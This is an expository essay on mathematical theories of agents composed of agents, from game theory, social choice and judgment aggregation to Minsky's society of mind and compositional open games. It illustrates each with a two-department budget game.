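# Mathematical formalisms for agents made of agents: open games, Cartesian frames and later attempts

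## What a theory of agents made of agents must describe

A firm has aims, and people who deal with it use them to predict whether it will enter a market, sue a rival or cut costs. Its departments also have aims, and these often differ. For example, purchasing prefers large orders and finance prefers small ones. We can usefully describe the firm as one agent or as several, and both descriptions are about the same people. The same pattern appears in states made of citizens, social movements made of members and bodies made of cells. A single human mind can also seem from the inside like several desires with different plans.

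Hierarchical agency is a situation in which it is useful to describe both a whole and its parts as agents. The whole is called a superagent and its parts are called subagents. A department is both, since it is part of a firm and has its own staff. Since 2016, several research groups have tried to build mathematics for such situations, with rules for composing agents into a larger agent or splitting a large one up. Jan Kulveit wrote in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced a good formalism. Kulveit leads the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague. His criteria for a good formalism are the most explicit in this literature, and they rest on an older idea about what makes something an agent.

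### When a collective counts as an agent

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out what it is made of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it works as its maker intended. For example, almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what it would do if filled with liquid helium requires the physical stance.

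The relevant stance here is the intentional stance, in which an observer treats a system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. The observer then predicts that the system will do whatever furthers those wants in light of those beliefs. Dennett held that if this procedure reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further hidden fact to look for.

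This seems far too generous, and Dennett himself raised the objection that it would count even a lectern as an agent. If we suppose that a lectern in a lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett answered that the stance adds nothing here, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing, and someone then chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The stance does add something in chess, where a player usually has a great many legal moves, and asking what the player wants and knows cuts them to perhaps half a dozen.

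A second worry is that agency then depends on the observer. Dennett's reply is that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter. He imagined Martians who could predict Wall Street particle by particle, down to the exact finger movements with which a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss a real pattern if they failed to see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. For firms, this means that a complete record of what every employee did would not make the pattern at the level of the firm go away.

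Kulveit uses a version of the same test based on description length. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he told Filan that an agent is a system that has a short and efficient description in terms of aims. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" takes a few words, while a physical description of the same event would be enormous.

The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen (2002), in *Organizations as true believers*, applied the same approach to a group, the Ford Motor Company. When petrol prices rise, Ford believes that people will buy fewer of its large vehicles, and it wants to avoid losing money on them. One can therefore predict that Ford will discount them, even without knowing who inside the company approves the discount. Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) makes the argument general. Economists and political scientists explain the behaviour of firms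 and states with the models of rational choice that they use for individuals, and where an explanation cannot do without a property, we have a provisional justification for thinking that the property is real. "Microsoft intends to raise profits" may therefore be more than shorthand for what its managers or shareholders intend.

The argument doesn't let everything in. List excludes the pedestrians who happen to be on a street right now, since treating them as one agent explains nothing. He also excludes workers on strike: they act jointly, but the agents are still the individual workers. On the other hand, he does not disqualify a group for quarrelling. Members may fight over what the group should do, and the group remains an agent as long as its overall behaviour is hard to explain otherwise. (A theory that covered only harmonious firms would not cover many firms.)

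I would not lean on this test too hard, and neither does its user.

Kulveit says he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real superagent from a group of agents who happen to be together, and he uses the intentional stance as an empirical stand-in. The stance can show that a firm and its departments both behave like agents, but not how the firm's aims depend on those of its departments.

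### Two departments and one budget

A small example shows that gap. A firm has two departments that each hold part of a budget. Each department chooses, at the same time as the other, whether to share its part (S) or hoard it (H). Each cell lists the first department's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second department shares (S) | Second department hoards (H) |
|---|---|---|
| **First department shares (S)** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
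| **First department hoards (H)** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists' standard tool for predicting its outcome is the Nash equilibrium, which is a choice for each player such that no player gains by changing only its own choice. At SS, either department can switch to hoarding and get 5 instead of 3, so SS is not an equilibrium. At SH, the first department can switch to hoarding and get 1 instead of 0, and at HS the second can do the same, so neither of these is an equilibrium. At HH, a department that switches to sharing gets 0 instead of 1, so HH is the only equilibrium. Each department does better by hoarding, whatever the other does.

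The table doesn't determine what the firm wants. If the firm cares about the total payoff, it ranks SS first with 6, then SH and HS with 5, and HH last with 2. If it cares about its worse-off department, it ranks SS first with 3, then HH with 1, and SH and HS last with 0. Both rankings put SS first, so an observer who ascribes either aim to the firm will predict SS, but the departments, left to themselves, end up at HH.

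Saying that the firm wants HH does not rescue its agency, because it repeats the mistake from the lectern example. That mistake is easier to make than it looks. A reader of Kulveit's dialogue replied with a toy model, which the reader called "extremely simplistic", that gives collective intent an exact definition. A choice counts as intended if some belief and some utility function (a number for each outcome, higher for better) make it the single best choice available. The same test applies to a group, with the members' joint choice treated as one choice.

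Now suppose two players can each name heads, name tails or flip a fair coin. If both flip, each flip can count as intended, because a player who expects the opponent to anticipate any definite call does best to flip. The pair's double flip can't count as intended, because it only averages over four outcomes that the pair could have picked outright, and an average is never better than the best outcome in it. So under the model, each player has intent but the pair does not. In the budget game, though, HH is a definite outcome and some utility function ranks it first, so the model allows one to say that the firm intends its own lowest total. Ruling this out requires predictions that hold up when circumstances change, as Dennett asked for, and a single observed choice can't provide them.

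The firm can also change the game. Suppose head office fines a department 3 for hoarding. Hoarding against a sharer now brings 2 instead of 5, and hoarding against a hoarder brings −2 instead of 1. Sharing is then best whatever the other department does, so SS becomes the only equilibrium, and "the firm wants the highest total" predicts the outcome correctly. Any fine above 2 would have the same effect. The example leaves open whether head office is the firm itself, a third department, or just a name for a rule that the two departments signed.

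### Kulveit's three requirements

Kulveit's first requirement is that the things at different levels of the hierarchy be of the same type, which makes the theory scale-free. His counterexample is a theory in which agents vote on the lower level and the result is a "contract". In the budget game, the contract might read "whoever hoards pays 3". This works as a remedy, but a contract has no beliefs and makes no choices. If a holding company bought this firm and a second one like it, the theory couldn't describe how the two firms would deal with each other, because its rules are for agents and it represents each firm as a contract. Someone would have to add a separate theory of contracts, and then another for whatever that theory produces.

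In the conversation with Filan, Kulveit said that social choice theory, the study of how to aggregate individual preferences, has this problem. He thinks it matters because a theory that changes type between levels has to treat one level, usually individual humans, as the only one with real agents. He does not want to build that assumption into the mathematics.

The second requirement is that the theory be expressive enough for real situations. Kulveit wants it to describe conflicts between levels, differences in their beliefs about the world, and goals that one level has about another, as when a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal. His hardest case, which he put to Filan, is the cult, where the members have lost agency and the group has gained it. Something has gone wrong, yet the members approve of what they do, and their utility functions, if written down, agree with what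 the cult wants.

The budget game shows why that is awkward. If each department's payoff becomes the firm's total, both get 6 at SS, 5 at SH or HS, and 2 at HH, so sharing is best for both and the conflict is gone. But the table is the same whether the departments came to care about the firm because membership served them well or because the firm wore down every other aim they had, so a well-functioning family and a cult could have the same payoffs. To tell them apart, a theory needs some record of how the parts acquired their aims, or some measure of how much they can still do for themselves. Kulveit also mentions the opposite failure, in which so much agency moves to the parts that the whole grows weak or falls apart.

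The third requirement is that the objects be agents in the sense of the intentional stance, which means they must represent beliefs and goals. We can check this using List's definition, which says that an intentional agent has states that encode how it believes things are, states that encode how it wants them to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings based on both. Kulveit thinks that Cartesian frames, one of the best-known attempts, fall short here because their objects have no goals.

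These three demands are hard to meet together, though not individually. Arithmetic is scale-free, because the sum of two numbers is a number, and ordinary decision theory describes the beliefs and goals of one agent at a time. Kulveit compares the subject today to the understanding of conflict and cooperation before game theory, when the relevant knowledge was scattered across military manuals and books on gambling. He thinks the lack of a theory is a particular problem for AI safety, since an AI system may have to reconcile conflicting aims, its own or its users'. Others doubt that the field needs such a theory. Kulveit regards game theory as good mathematics for agents on the same level, which is how the table above treats the two departments, leaving out the firm they belong to.

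For each formalism, then, the budget game raises four questions:

- What kind of mathematical thing is the firm?
- What does the firm want, and how does that follow from what the departments want?
- Can one split the firm back into its two departments?
- What happens when the firm is better off at SS and each department is better off hoarding?

### Boxes, wires and composition

Several of the formalisms take their rules for combining parts from category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things connect. The basics can be drawn as boxes, with wires for their inputs and outputs. For example, purchasing is a box that turns a budget into materials, and production is a box that turns materials into goods. Since the output of purchasing is the input of production, the two can be connected to form a larger box that turns a budget into goods.

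In a category, the kinds of thing on the wires (budgets, materials, goods) are the objects, and the boxes are the morphisms. If *f* is a morphism from A to B and *g* is a morphism from B to C, there must be a composite *g* ∘ *f* from A to C. Composition must be associative, meaning that it makes no difference which pair one joins first. For example, if a sales department *h* turns goods into revenue, then *h* ∘ (*g* ∘ *f*) = (*h* ∘ *g*) ∘ *f*. Every object must also have an identity morphism, a box that passes its input through unchanged.

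Chaining puts boxes end to end, while a monoidal product, written ⊗, puts them side by side and treats the pair as one box. If *f* goes from A to B and *k* goes from C to D, then *f* ⊗ *k* goes from A ⊗ C to B ⊗ D. The two operations must be compatible. For example, suppose two factories each have a purchasing department that feeds into a production department. Chaining the departments within each factory and then putting the factories side by side must give the same system as pairing the purchasing departments, pairing the production departments, and then chaining the pairs.

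The interface of a system consists of the wires that stick out of it. Once purchasing and production are joined, the wire that carries materials is on the inside, and only the budget going in and the goods coming out are visible from outside. A different production department with the same interface and the same behaviour could replace the first, and nobody outside could tell.

Category theory is appealing for a theory of agents made of agents because joining two boxes gives another box, which seems to meet Kulveit's first requirement automatically. (By "object" he means whatever represents an agent, which in some frameworks, including open games, is a morphism.) The third requirement is not met automatically, because nothing in the definition of a morphism involves believing or wanting anything.

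The larger attraction is that understanding the parts should let us understand the whole. A firm with ten departments and two choices for each has 1,024 joint choices, and adding an eleventh department should not mean redoing the whole analysis. Engineers expect to work out what a circuit does from its components and their wiring. The same approach works almost trivially in the original budget game, because hoarding is best for each department whatever the other does, so we can solve the departments separately and combine the answers.

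This no longer works if the payoff for hoarding against a sharer drops from 5 to 2 and the rest of the table stays the same. Each department then does best to share if the other shares and to hoard if the other hoards. SS and HH are both equilibria, and we can't work out either department's best choice in isolation. We can describe a department on its own only by its response rule, which gives the choice it would make in each situation the rest of the firm might present. Combining the two rules gives both equilibria. The theory must therefore compose responses to contexts, and the interface must carry each department's choice out and the consequences of that choice back in.

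## Groups of agents in game theory and social choice, 1944–2015

Economists and philosophers had mathematical theories of groups of agents long before anyone drew agents as boxes and wires. The oldest of these theories, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the founding book of game theory, describes each group of players by a single number.

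### Coalitions as numbers

A coalitional game consists of a set of players and a characteristic function *v*, which assigns a worth to every coalition, or subset of the players. A coalition's worth is the total payoff its members can guarantee themselves by acting together, whatever the other players do.

In the budget game, a department acting alone may get 0 if it shares, because the other may hoard, but it gets at least 1 if it hoards. So *v*({1}) = *v*({2}) = 1. Together the departments can choose any cell of the table, and the largest total is 6, at SS, so *v*({1,2}) = 6.

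The pair gains 4 by cooperating, and much of the theory is about how to divide such gains. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by leaving. Here it contains every split of the 6 that gives each department at least 1. The Shapley value gives each player its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join, here 3 each.

These answers concern what each department might receive. The firm itself appears only as the number 6, with no aims or choices of its own. We also can't calculate the worth of a larger group from the worths of the firms in it. Suppose a holding company buys this firm and a second one that is also worth 6. The four departments can guarantee at least 12, since each pair can go on doing what it did before. But to find their actual worth, we have to work out what the four departments could do jointly.

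The number also leaves out how the firm works inside. The original game and the variant where hoarding against a sharer yields 2 instead of 5 have the same characteristic function, with worths of 1, 1 and 6, but SS is an equilibrium only in the variant.

A single number makes sense only if the departments can transfer payoff to each other, as they could with money. Kaneko and Wooders's *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games* describes a more general theory in which each coalition has a set of feasible outcomes instead. For the two departments, this set would contain the four pairs of payoffs in the table. It shows which outcomes the firm could achieve, but still doesn't specify which of them the firm would prefer.

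### Group preferences

An obvious remedy is to give the group preferences of its own, but Kenneth Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) showed how hard this is when we know only how the members rank the options. Suppose a rule turns every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, the rule cannot satisfy all three of these conditions: the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do; the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two; and no member is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

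The budget game shows how a reasonable rule can break the condition about pairs. The first department ranks the outcomes HS, SS, HH, SH, and the second ranks them SH, SS, HH, HS. The rule gives an outcome 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second, 1 for each third and 0 for each last. SS wins with 4 points, ahead of HS and SH with 3 and HH with 2. If the first department moves SS to last place and the second changes nothing, SS falls to 2 points and HS stays at 3. The firm now ranks HS above SS, although neither department has changed its preference between them. A rule that always yields a ranking and avoids such reversals must either make one department a dictator or sometimes overrule both.

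Rankings leave out how strongly a member prefers one outcome to another. Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) used preferences over lotteries, which contain some of that information. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown that if an agent's preferences over lotteries are consistent in certain ways, we can give each outcome a number, called the agent's utility for that outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

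Harsanyi assumed that each member has preferences of this kind and that the group does too. The only link he required between them was Pareto indifference: if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent as well. It follows that

*u* = Σ *aᵢuᵢ* + *b*,

where *u* is the group's utility, *uᵢ* is the utility of member *i*, *aᵢ* is that member's weight, and *b* is a constant that affects no choice. So the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. (The theorem is correct, but Coulhon and Mongin (1989) noted that Harsanyi's first proof was faulty and offered another.)

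The budget game shows why such a modest link has such a strong consequence. Suppose a coin toss decides between HS and SH. Each department then expects 2.5. Each also expects 2.5 from a lottery that gives SS with probability ¾ and HH with probability ¼. Both departments are indifferent between the two lotteries, so the firm must be too:

½*u*(HS) + ½*u*(SH) = ¾*u*(SS) + ¼*u*(HH).

A firm that adds up its departments' payoffs satisfies this equation, with 5 on each side. A firm that values each outcome by the payoff of its worse-off department does not, because the left side is 0 and the right side is 2.5. The payoff table allowed either aim, but Harsanyi's assumptions rule out valuing outcomes by the worse-off department. The general proof works in the same way. Pareto indifference makes the group's utility depend only on the members' expected utilities. Mixing lotteries averages the expected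 utilities of both the group and its members, so the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

With equal weights, the firm picks SS, which has the highest total. But the theorem doesn't specify the weights, and if the first department's weight is more than one and a half times the second's, the firm prefers HS. What counts as "equal weights" also depends on how each department's utilities are scaled. Doubling all of the first department's utilities would leave its preferences unchanged, but the totals would become 10 at HS and 9 at SS, so the firm would pick HS.

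Ethicists disputed what these numbers mean, because Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount that Amartya Sen thought the theorem hardly relevant to social ethics. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses what John Broome called "the standard objection", that the summed numbers may have no connection to well-being. A theory of group agency can set that objection aside, since it is about what the firm wants rather than what is morally best, but it still needs an account of where the weights come from.

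Disagreement about facts causes a further problem. Harsanyi's lotteries have probabilities that everyone accepts, whereas in Leonard Savage's version of decision theory each agent has its own. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out that Harsanyi's theorem does not extend well to Savage's setting. Suppose the departments consider a deal to play HS if demand rises and SH if it falls. The first department is 90 per cent sure that demand will rise, and the second is 90 per cent sure that it will fall. Each expects 4.5 from the deal and prefers it to the 3 it would get at SS. But a firm that adds up their payoffs rejects the deal, because the total is 5 whatever happens to demand, compared with 6 at SS.

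Harsanyi's theorem does keep the same type of object at both levels. The firm and the departments all have utility functions, and we could add two firms' utilities to get those of a holding company. But nobody could recover the original departments from the sum, because the same totals could come from departments that care only about the firm and are never tempted to hoard. The theorem also doesn't describe how a firm that wants SS would get two hoarding departments to carry it out. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who later proposed a theory of coalitional agency, also objected to this kind of aggregation.

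### The discursive dilemma

A group needs beliefs as well as preferences, and combining beliefs is difficult even when they are yes-or-no judgments. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate this with a court of three judges. The law requires the court to find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
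|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | yes | no | no |
| **Judge 2** | no | yes | no |
| **Judge 3** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two premises and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. The defendant is liable if the judges vote on the premises and deduce the verdict, but not if they vote directly on the verdict.

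In another of their examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities think that the danger is serious, that the device would work, and that the loss of pay is bearable. But each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice.

The problem extends beyond majority voting. List and Pettit proved that no rule satisfying both anonymity and systematicity can turn every possible combination of rational individual judgments into rational group judgments. Anonymity means that it makes no difference who holds which views. Systematicity means that the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. Rational judgments are complete (they include each proposition or its negation), are consistent, and include everything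 that follows from them.

The court example shows why. "There was a contract", "there was a breach" and "there was not both a contract and a breach" each have exactly two supporters. Under an even-handed rule, only the number of supporters can matter, so the court must accept all three statements or none of them. It can't accept all three, because they contradict each other. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept that there was both a contract and a breach, and therefore that there was a contract, which it has refused to accept.

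The theorem applies to any group of two or more members whose questions include two separate claims, their conjunction and its negation. Later work connects it more closely to Arrow's theorem. For example, *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2009) discusses which sets of propositions a group can judge under requirements modelled on Arrow's.

Real groups do reach verdicts, so they must give up one of the conditions. The members' views may happen to line up from left to right, so that the supporters of each proposition are all on one side of its opponents. In an odd-numbered group, the majority then always agrees with the member in the middle, whose views are consistent. A group can also give the directors authority to settle the matter, or it can demand a larger majority. But if the court required more than two thirds, it would reach no judgment on any of its three questions.

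### List and Pettit's defence of group agency

Voting on the premises and deducing the rest gives up systematicity, since the group treats its conclusion differently from its premises. This procedure is central to List and Pettit's argument in *Group agency* (2011) that there really are group agents over and above the individuals who compose them. If the three employees vote on the premises, the company accepts a pay sacrifice that every one of them rejects. To predict what the company will do, we need to know their opinions on the premises and how the company combines them, because counting their opinions on the sacrifice would give the wrong answer. On their account, a group under a dictator has no attitudes of its own, because its attitudes are the dictator's.

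*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) disputes that such cases show there are group agents we can't readily reduce to individuals. The employees' vote gives a reason for doubt, since anyone who knows the rule and how the three voted on the premises can deduce the company's decision without ascribing any beliefs to the company.

Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, points out that members may also vote dishonestly. Suppose Judge 1 cares more about the verdict than about the premises. Judge 1 thinks the defendant is not liable, but under the premise-based procedure the court will find liability. Judge 1 can prevent this by voting "no" on the contract as well. The court then denies that there was a valid contract, although two of its three judges believe there was one. Moen argues that such voting can leave a group with false beliefs that we can explain only by looking at the members'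 incentives, and that treating groups as agents is reliable only under ideal circumstances. I think this is a serious objection when members care mainly about the result, as the departments in the budget game do.

Judge 1's vote also illustrates a difference between how the theory treats the judges and how it treats the court. A court's judgments have the same form as a judge's, so a higher body could count them as one vote among several. But the judges choose how to vote, and may take account of what their colleagues will do, whereas the theorem represents the court only by its resulting judgments, with no choices or aims of its own.

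### Minsky's society of mind

These theories all start with members who already have preferences or beliefs, whereas Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) breaks a whole mind down into parts that have neither. The idea grew partly out of a robot that Minsky and Seymour Papert built at MIT in the late 1960s, which used a camera and a mechanical hand to copy structures made of children's blocks. Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003) recounts that they found no single method adequate even for this task.

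In a section called *The World of Blocks*, Minsky imagines a child's mind that contains an agent called Builder, which makes towers. Builder gets help from simpler agents, such as Find, which looks for a block, and Grasp, which takes hold of it. Minsky calls Builder an "agency" when it is viewed from the outside and seems to know how to build towers. He calls it an "agent" when it is viewed from the inside, where there are only switches that turn each other on and off, and it can't know anything.

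Minsky made this change of type deliberately. He wanted to explain intelligence, so he insisted that none of the smallest parts be intelligent. Otherwise, he wrote, the theory would resemble the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a person hidden inside. This is a good reason to depart from Kulveit's first requirement, because a theory whose parts are all agents in the full sense can explain how agents combine, but not how agency arises from things that lack it.

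Minsky did not explain mathematically how that happens. He wrote in the book's *Prologue* that there was "nothing very technical" in it, and Singh explains that Minsky was not looking for a unifying mathematical theory. Each agent can be a different kind of process with its own way of representing things. The most common kind, the K-line, turns on a particular set of other agents, such as those that solved a similar problem before. K-lines can reactivate a useful group, but they provide no general rule for deciding which groups form an agency or deriving an agency's goal from the way its parts are connected. The agents also don't share a type of interface, so there is no general test for whether replacing Find with a different agent would leave Builder's behaviour unchanged. By 2003, Singh could find few attempts to implement much of the theory, which he attributed partly to Minsky having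 scattered its mechanical details through the book.

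## Open games: composing strategic decisions, 2016–2021

Minsky's agents had no common interface, but open games give every piece of a strategic situation the same kind of interface, whether the piece is one department's choice, a payoff table or a whole market. Game theory seemed poorly suited to this approach, because each player's best choice depends on what everyone else does.

*Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) introduced open games. The paper begins with reasons to doubt that game theory can be compositional. In a prisoner's dilemma such as the budget game, each player does best to defect, though a single agent in charge of both would have them cooperate. If the same two players repeat the game forever, cooperation can become an equilibrium, whereas repeating the equilibrium of a single round only ever gives defection. So we can't, in general, build the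 equilibria of a large game from the equilibria of its parts.

This is a good argument against combining lists of equilibria, and the later theory does not refute it. Ghani and colleagues instead combined response rules, like the ones we needed for the variant of the budget game where hoarding against a sharer yields only 2. The rules of composition then determine which situation each part faces.

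### Selection functions

The response rules came from work by Martin Escardó and Paulo Oliva on selection functions. Suppose an agent must pick from a set of choices X, and a function *k* gives the outcome, in a set R, that would follow from each choice. A selection function δ takes the whole function *k* as its input and returns the choices that the agent would accept:

δ : (X → R) → subsets of X.

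The usual example is argmax, which returns every choice with the highest outcome. If a department's counterpart hoards, the department faces *k*(S) = 0 and *k*(H) = 1, so argmax returns {H}. Argmax gives an answer for every payoff table, so the department's goal no longer depends on any particular one.

The definition does not require agents to maximise. *Higher-order Games with Dependent Types* (2022) describes noughts and crosses by alternating argmax with argmin, which returns the choices with the lowest outcome. Ghani and colleagues use a selection function that accepts a choice *x* only if its outcome *k*(*x*) is *x* itself. If a player's outcome is the other player's choice, this function makes the player want to match the other. Two such players play a coordination game, while one such player and an opponent who wants to differ play matching pennies, which has no equilibrium unless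 the players may randomise.

*Higher-Order Game Theory* (2015) recounts how the general form of these functions unified earlier definitions from proof theory and type theory. For games in which players move in turn, Escardó and Oliva defined a product of selection functions. *A Game-Theoretic Computational Interpretation of Proofs in Classical Analysis* (2012) explains that this product builds a strategy for the whole game from a local strategy for each round. *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals* (2013) extended the theory to simultaneous moves.

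*Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions* (2018) shows that when selection functions may return several acceptable choices, their product does not in general compute the subgame perfect equilibria. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, every player's plan would be optimal even at points that play never reaches. Open games also have wires for two things that a selection function leaves out: what the agent saw before choosing, and what its choice returns to agents who moved earlier.

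### The four wires

An open game G from (X, S) to (Y, R) has four wires, each labelled with the set of things it can carry. (This S is a set and has nothing to do with S for sharing.)

- X carries observations, which the players in G see before they act.
- Y carries their moves.
- R carries utility, which comes back to G as a result of those moves.
- S carries coutility, which G returns to whoever moved before it.

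X and Y run forwards in time, while R and S run backwards. Ghani and colleagues explain coutility, the least familiar of the four, with the example of buying champagne through a friend. You give some money to a friend who knows about wine and ask for a bottle. Your friend sees the money, goes to a shop and later hands you the bottle. The bottle is the coutility of your friend's game and the utility of yours.

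Besides its wires, an open game has four components:

- a set Σ of strategies, where each element lists a strategy for every player inside G;
- a play function P : Σ × X → Y, which gives the move that follows from a strategy and an observation;
- a coutility function C : Σ × X × R → S, which gives what G passes back;
- an equilibrium condition E, which picks out a set E(*x*, *k*) of strategies for each context (*x*, *k*).

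In a context, *x* is what has already happened and *k* : Y → R gives the utility that would come back after each possible move. However complicated the rest of the game may be, the single function *k* stands for its whole future. Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2019), in *Bayesian open games*, describe a context as a game with a hole in it, which the open game fills. An open game therefore has equilibria only relative to a context. (The 2016 definition uses best responses, and the equilibria are the strategies that are best responses to themselves.)

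Once we fix a strategy, P and C form a lens, a pair of maps, one carrying information forward and the other carrying feedback backward. Lenses originally described databases, where the forward map shows a user part of the database and the backward map updates the whole with the user's edit. Bolt and colleagues suggest thinking of players as lenses that care about the feedback they receive.

The simplest game with a player in it is a decision, an open game from (X, 1) to (Y, ℝ). Here ℝ is the set of real numbers, and 1 is a set with a single element, so a wire labelled 1 carries no information. A strategy σ is a function from observations in X to moves in Y, and it belongs to E(*x*, *k*) if and only if σ(*x*) is in argmax *k*. Zero-player games have exactly one strategy, which is always in equilibrium. They represent the parts of a game that involve no choice, such as rules and payoff tables.

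### Sequential and parallel composition

Suppose G runs from (X, S) to (Y, R), and H runs from (Y, R) to (Z, Q). Their sequential composite H ∘ G plays G first and then H. A pair of strategies (σ, τ) is an equilibrium of the composite in context (*x*, *k*) if and only if

- σ ∈ E_G(*x*, *k*′), where *k*′(*y*) = C_H(τ, *y*, *k*(P_H(τ, *y*))), and
- τ ∈ E_H(P_G(σ, *x*), *k*).

The second line means that H responds to the move that G actually made. In the first line, *k*′ gives the utility that each possible move would return to G, which is needed to judge those moves. To find it, H responds to the move with τ, *k* gives the resulting utility, and H's coutility function passes it back to G.

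Parallel composition, G ⊗ H, is for simultaneous moves. Suppose G observes *x*₁ and H observes *x*₂, and *k* takes both of their moves and returns a pair of utilities. Then (σ₁, σ₂) is an equilibrium if and only if

σ₁ ∈ E_G(*x*₁, *k*₁) and σ₂ ∈ E_H(*x*₂, *k*₂),

where *k*₁(*y*₁) is the first entry of *k*(*y*₁, P_H(σ₂, *x*₂)) and *k*₂(*y*₂) is the second entry of *k*(P_G(σ₁, *x*₁), *y*₂).

We hold H's strategy fixed and check whether G's is acceptable, then hold G's fixed and check H's. If both games are decisions, a pair of strategies that passes both checks is a Nash equilibrium. Ghani (2025) writes this as Nash = argmax ⊗ argmax in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*. The circular part of Nash's definition is entirely in ⊗, so neither department's description mentions equilibrium between players.

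### Building the budget game

Each department makes its decision without observing anything, so it is an open game from (1, 1) to ({S, H}, ℝ), and its strategy is just S or H. Placing the two side by side gives an open game F = D₁ ⊗ D₂, which sends out a pair of choices and receives a pair of payoffs. F contains two maximisers but no table assigning payoffs to their choices, so it is not yet the budget game.

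We use the budget table as *k* and apply the parallel condition to each pair of strategies. For each department, we compare the payoffs from sharing and hoarding while holding the other department's choice fixed.

| Strategies | First department's options | Second department's options | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | share 3, hoard 5 | share 3, hoard 5 | no, both would switch |
| SH | share 0, hoard 1 | share 3, hoard 5 | no, the first would switch |
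| HS | share 3, hoard 5 | share 0, hoard 1 | no, the second would switch |
| HH | share 0, hoard 1 | share 0, hoard 1 | yes |

HH is the only equilibrium, as we found by hand in the first section. The advantage is that F stays the same when the table changes. In the variant where hoarding against a sharer brings 2, the same F has equilibria SS and HH.

Head office's fine of 3 for hoarding becomes a zero-player game placed after the departments. Its forward map passes their choices on unchanged, and its backward map subtracts 3 from the payoff of each department that hoarded. By the sequential rule, each department responds to its payoffs after the fine, and SS is the only equilibrium, as before.

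Unlike the contract in Kulveit's counterexample, this fine has the same type as the departments, so we can keep composing them with other games. But they share a type only because the definition of an open game is broad enough to include things with no beliefs or desires, such as a fine.

### What the category theorem guarantees

Ghani and colleagues prove as their central theorem that open games form a symmetric monoidal category. The objects are pairs of sets such as (X, S), and the morphisms are open games. Two games count as equal if they differ only in how we label their strategies. "Symmetric" means that we can swap two games placed side by side by crossing their wires. Any correctly wired arrangement of open games is therefore itself an open game, and we get the same game whichever pieces we join first.

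The theorem also justifies drawing open games as string diagrams, in which boxes stand for games and lines for wires. Piedeleu and Zanasi (2023), in *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists*, explain that such a diagram is also formal syntax. It leaves out the brackets that would record the order in which the parts were assembled.

The theorem does not guarantee that a composite has an equilibrium. Matching pennies, a composite of two decisions, has none when the players can't randomise. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that players behave sensibly, since the definition places no conditions on E. A game whose equilibrium condition rejects every strategy in every context is still an open game. The theorem doesn't make large games quick to solve either. For the firm with ten departments, *k* must still give payoffs for all 1,024 joint choices. Ghani and colleagues hoped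 that algorithms could exploit the way a game is put together, but left this as future work.

The missing brackets matter for a theory of agents made of agents. Suppose a holding company owns two firms with two departments each. Placing the firms side by side gives (D₁ ⊗ D₂) ⊗ (D₃ ⊗ D₄). By associativity, this is the same game as D₁ ⊗ (D₂ ⊗ D₃) ⊗ D₄, in which the middle two departments form a firm. Parallel composition therefore does not record which departments belong to which firm. Only extra wiring can represent a firm, such as a fine that applies only to that firm's departments.

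### Why the composite need not be an agent

F sends out choices, receives payoffs and has an equilibrium condition, just as a department does. These similarities do not by themselves show that the firm is a larger agent of the same kind, one that wants whatever F selects.

To test this, suppose the firm gives its departments' payoffs non-negative weights *a* and *b*, not both zero. HH is then worth *a* + *b*, and SS is worth 3*a* + 3*b*, which is three times as much whatever the weights are. HH therefore never maximises the weighted sum, so a group that satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions with non-negative weights would never choose it.

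No aim, however strange, can explain what F selects in both the original table and the variant. Setting both weights to −1 would explain the original table, since it ranks HH highest, as if the firm wanted its departments to do badly. But suppose a function *w* gives the firm's value for each pair of payoffs, and F always selects exactly the outcomes with the highest *w*. In the original table F selects only HH, so *w*(1, 1) must be greater than *w*(3, 3). In the variant F selects both SS and HH, so *w*(1, 1) must equal *w*(3, 3), which is a contradiction. Letting the firm's value depend on the choices as well as the payoffs doesn't help, since SS and HH each have the same payoffs in both tables.

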